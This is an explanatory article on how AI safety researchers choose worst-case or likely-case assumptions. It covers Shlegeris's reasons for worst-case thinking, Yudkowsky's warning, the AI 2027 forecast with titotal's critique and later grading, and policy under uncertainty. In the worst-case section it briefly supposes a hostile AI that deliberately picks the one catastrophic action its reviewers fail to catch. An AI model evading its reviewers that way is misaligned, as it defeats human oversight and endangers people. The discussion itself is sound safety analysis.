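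## Which assumptions AI safety researchers work under

AI safety researchers have to make assumptions about how fast AI will progress and whether people will be able to inspect a model's inner workings, because a safety technique may work only if progress is slow or only if such inspection is possible. Some researchers assume the worst case. Others assume the case they think is most likely, or the one in which their work would make the most difference.

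### Six reasons to assume the worst

In his 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave six distinct reasons why people in the field assume the worst, and argued that they often confuse these reasons. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Reason to assume the worst | Example | What it needs from probability |
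|---|---|---|
| An adversary is looking for your mistakes | A hostile AI searches for a harmful action its reviewers will miss | The chance that such an adversary exists and can succeed |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Training could produce many different models, most of them unsafe | The share that are bad |
| A general solution is worth having | Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message | Nothing |
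| Work does more good in a worse future | An optimist prepares for a harder problem than expected | The chance of that future, and the effect of the work in it |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels training data | The combined chance of all of them |
| People tend to be too optimistic | Plans leave out delays and setbacks | A correction to the original estimate |

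Shlegeris wrote the post after catching himself confusing a hostile AI with a bad set of possibilities. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 possible actions, 10 of them catastrophic, and its reviewers can spot 9 of those 10. If the system picks at random, the reviewers cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. If it is hostile and good at searching, it finds the one catastrophic action they miss, so their review barely reduces the risk.

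Training is not hostile in this way. It may still produce a dangerous model, but only because dangerous models are common among those it could produce. If half of those models were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. So a critic who calls the danger far-fetched is disputing its probability, and the researcher has to answer with evidence.

Cryptographers design codes on the assumption that someone is eavesdropping on every message. Few people are watched that closely, but a code that defeats an eavesdropper also works for everybody else. Shlegeris describes alignment researchers who develop a training method on the assumption that they will have no tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't rely on them. A comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier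 to reason about than a realistic one. But if researchers assume every difficulty at once, the problem may have no solution, or none that a developer would pay for.

A terrorist among the labellers is one of perhaps 100 equally unlikely problems. If each has an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. Fixing one hardly changes that figure, but fixing 50 lowers it to about 40%.

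The researcher Mary Phuong suggested separating what people should believe from where they should focus. A hostile AI is a reason to believe things will go badly. The cryptographer's reason is only about which problem to work on, so someone can accept it and still expect things to go well. Some of the disagreement over probability and usefulness comes from mistaking claims about focus for claims about belief.

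### Where work makes the most difference

Shlegeris also gives a mathematical reason to focus on futures where disaster is about 50% likely, even if other futures are worse or more likely. Suppose humanity's chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped curve (a logistic function) that depends on alignment progress relative to the difficulty of the problem. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a little extra progress changes that chance about 25 times as much where disaster is 50% likely as where it is 1% or 99% likely.

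An invented researcher has three possible futures in mind and a project that adds the same small amount of progress in each.

| | Easy future | Middling future | Hard future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this future | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster without the project | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Reduction from the project (percentage points) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability × reduction | 0.07 | 0.625 | 0.005 |

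Almost nine-tenths of the project's value comes from the middling future, which the researcher thinks is only 25% likely. Another project that did more good in the middling future but none in the other two would probably be the better choice.

This researcher puts the overall chance of disaster at about 18%, so concentrating on the middling future means preparing for something worse than expected. A pessimist might give the hard future a 90% chance and the middling one a 9% chance. The products would then be 0.09 and 0.225, so the pessimist should also concentrate on the middling future, even though that means assuming things are better than the pessimist expects.

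### Yudkowsky's warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considered disaster almost certain, warned in 2022 that pessimists can fool themselves by planning around convenient assumptions. Someone sees that a plan will fail if the world is as it appears, reasons that everyone is doomed in that case anyway, and carries on as if some more convenient fact were true. People rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away the next piece of bad news too, usually without keeping count, and end up planning for a world that has almost no chance of existing. Yudkowsky wrote that if the argument ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

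In the pessimist's calculation, the project does 25 times as much good in the middling future as in the hard one, so the middling future is worth choosing if its probability is above roughly 4%. Suppose that future depends on convenient assumptions that are independent and each 20% likely. Its probability is 20% with one assumption, 4% with two, which is about break-even, and 0.8% with three. With three, the researcher would do more good by working on the hard future.

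Yudkowsky's warning defeats the rule when people stop multiplying by the probability or exaggerate how much good the work would do. He thought that in a field this new, a clever scheme that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and that such schemes also take resources from better work and often do harm. If humanity survives, he expected the reason to be a surprise nobody had planned on. People would be best placed to use that surprise if they had kept working on the problem as it really looked.

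The warning is not a decisive objection to a researcher who makes only one assumption, states its probability and does work that is harmless if the assumption is wrong. Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic behind the rule, and said he worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed close to 50%, where effort matters most. The warning also does not apply directly to the optimist, whose assumption is uncomfortable. Pessimistic assumptions can accumulate too, but the researcher is more likely to notice, because the problem soon becomes impossible to solve.

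*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies to Yudkowsky, accepting his aim of improving humanity's odds but arguing that his talk of dying with dignity is demotivating. It proposes a different motto from card games, where playing to your outs means playing as if you will draw one of the few cards that could still win. Unlike a card player, who knows which cards those are, a researcher may know only a few of the ways things could still go well.

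### What AI 2027 claimed

A researcher who plans for the most likely future needs a description of it. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and during 2027 becomes far more capable than people. In one ending developers keep racing, and in the other they slow down. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that they wrote it because no good scenario followed events through to the end.

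Shell's planners wanted to change how managers thought, while Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They called the story their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, not that it would probably arrive by then. A forecast might give a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 48% to later or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but there would be an 80% chance that it was the wrong year, and the median would be 2029.

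Scott Alexander, another author, explained this at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. While the team was writing, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members had later dates. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. The website had no note about the most likely year until November 2025, and many people saw the headline without the explanation, as happened with RCP8.5.

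### The fault in the timeline model

The AI 2027 team supported its dates with a computer model of when AI would outperform human programmers. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, examines the model's code. One of the team's two methods used METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The team gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

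The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling would then take 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and infinitely many would take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The model therefore implied that AI could complete tasks of any length after 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon.

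Suppose AI outperforms programmers once it can do a ten-year task, or 20,000 working hours. The curve reaches that point in about 37 months if AI starts at 15 minutes, and in just under 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. Making AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays that point by only about eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two times would be about 6 years and 20 years.

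The curve could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledges. But the 10% figure was among the most influential in the model, and the team had given little justification for it and no uncertainty range. Lifland checked the critique for errors, disagreed with parts of it and agreed to several changes. His updated model treats the 10% as uncertain.

### How the predictions had fared by late 2026

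Specific predictions are easier to check than a model. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
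| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI was at that level by October |
| Coding automation in early 2026 | Largely right |
| Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| A large rise in public concern with AI | No rise in the survey the authors had chosen |

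The authors graded themselves, but an independent *AI 2027 tracker* also publishes evidence for and against each prediction.

Their forecasts moved much more than the grades. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

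In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

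Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The evidence for this revision has gaps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in everything else. People who expect slower progress often think the obstacle is collecting data in other fields, which METR did not study.

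Even so, anyone who dismissed the scenario because its model was faulty would have misjudged the pace of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These results don't fix the scenario's model, but a bad argument can still have a roughly correct conclusion.

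*AI 2027* was weaker on politics, with misses on China and public opinion. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical forecasts held up but most of the political ones did not. *AI 2027* is therefore a better guide for a researcher predicting what future models will be able to do than for a government predicting how its rivals will behave.

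According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo writes down a detailed course of events, later checks how far along it the world has progressed, and adjusts his forecast. This works because each dated prediction can be right or wrong on its own, even if the scenario as a whole never comes true.

### Policies for either forecast

titotal objects most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" instead of making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy, made a similar argument about governments in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But they know that others expect something closer to *AI 2027*, so they propose policies that would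 help, or at least do no harm, if their own forecast is wrong.

They call their approach resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Examples include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few systems staying safe.

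Most of these measures are worth having under either forecast, and many are cheap. The hardest decisions are about measures that look good under only one forecast. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If their forecast is right, a pause could matter more than all the resilience measures combined, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would delay large benefits for little gain in safety. Preferring policies that suit both forecasts rules out a long pause, however likely the faster forecast becomes.

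*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, argues that there may not always be a plan that works well whether human-level AI arrives soon or decades from now. Someone who expects it within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing some of each could prepare a person poorly for either case.

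Suppose an agency can run an urgent programme, worth 10 if very capable AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives late, or a patient programme, worth 0 if it arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. The urgent programme is better if the chance of an early arrival is above about 29%. A compromise worth 5 if AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late would never be the best choice, but a compromise worth 6 and 5 would be best if the chance of an early arrival were between about 14% and 43%.

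Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on how good a compromise anyone can design. One possible compromise on a pause is to prepare for it now, for example by setting up inspectors and ways to check what rival data centres are doing, but to start it only when agreed warning signs appear. That would sacrifice far less than stopping now, but it would work only if the signs appeared early enough to act on.
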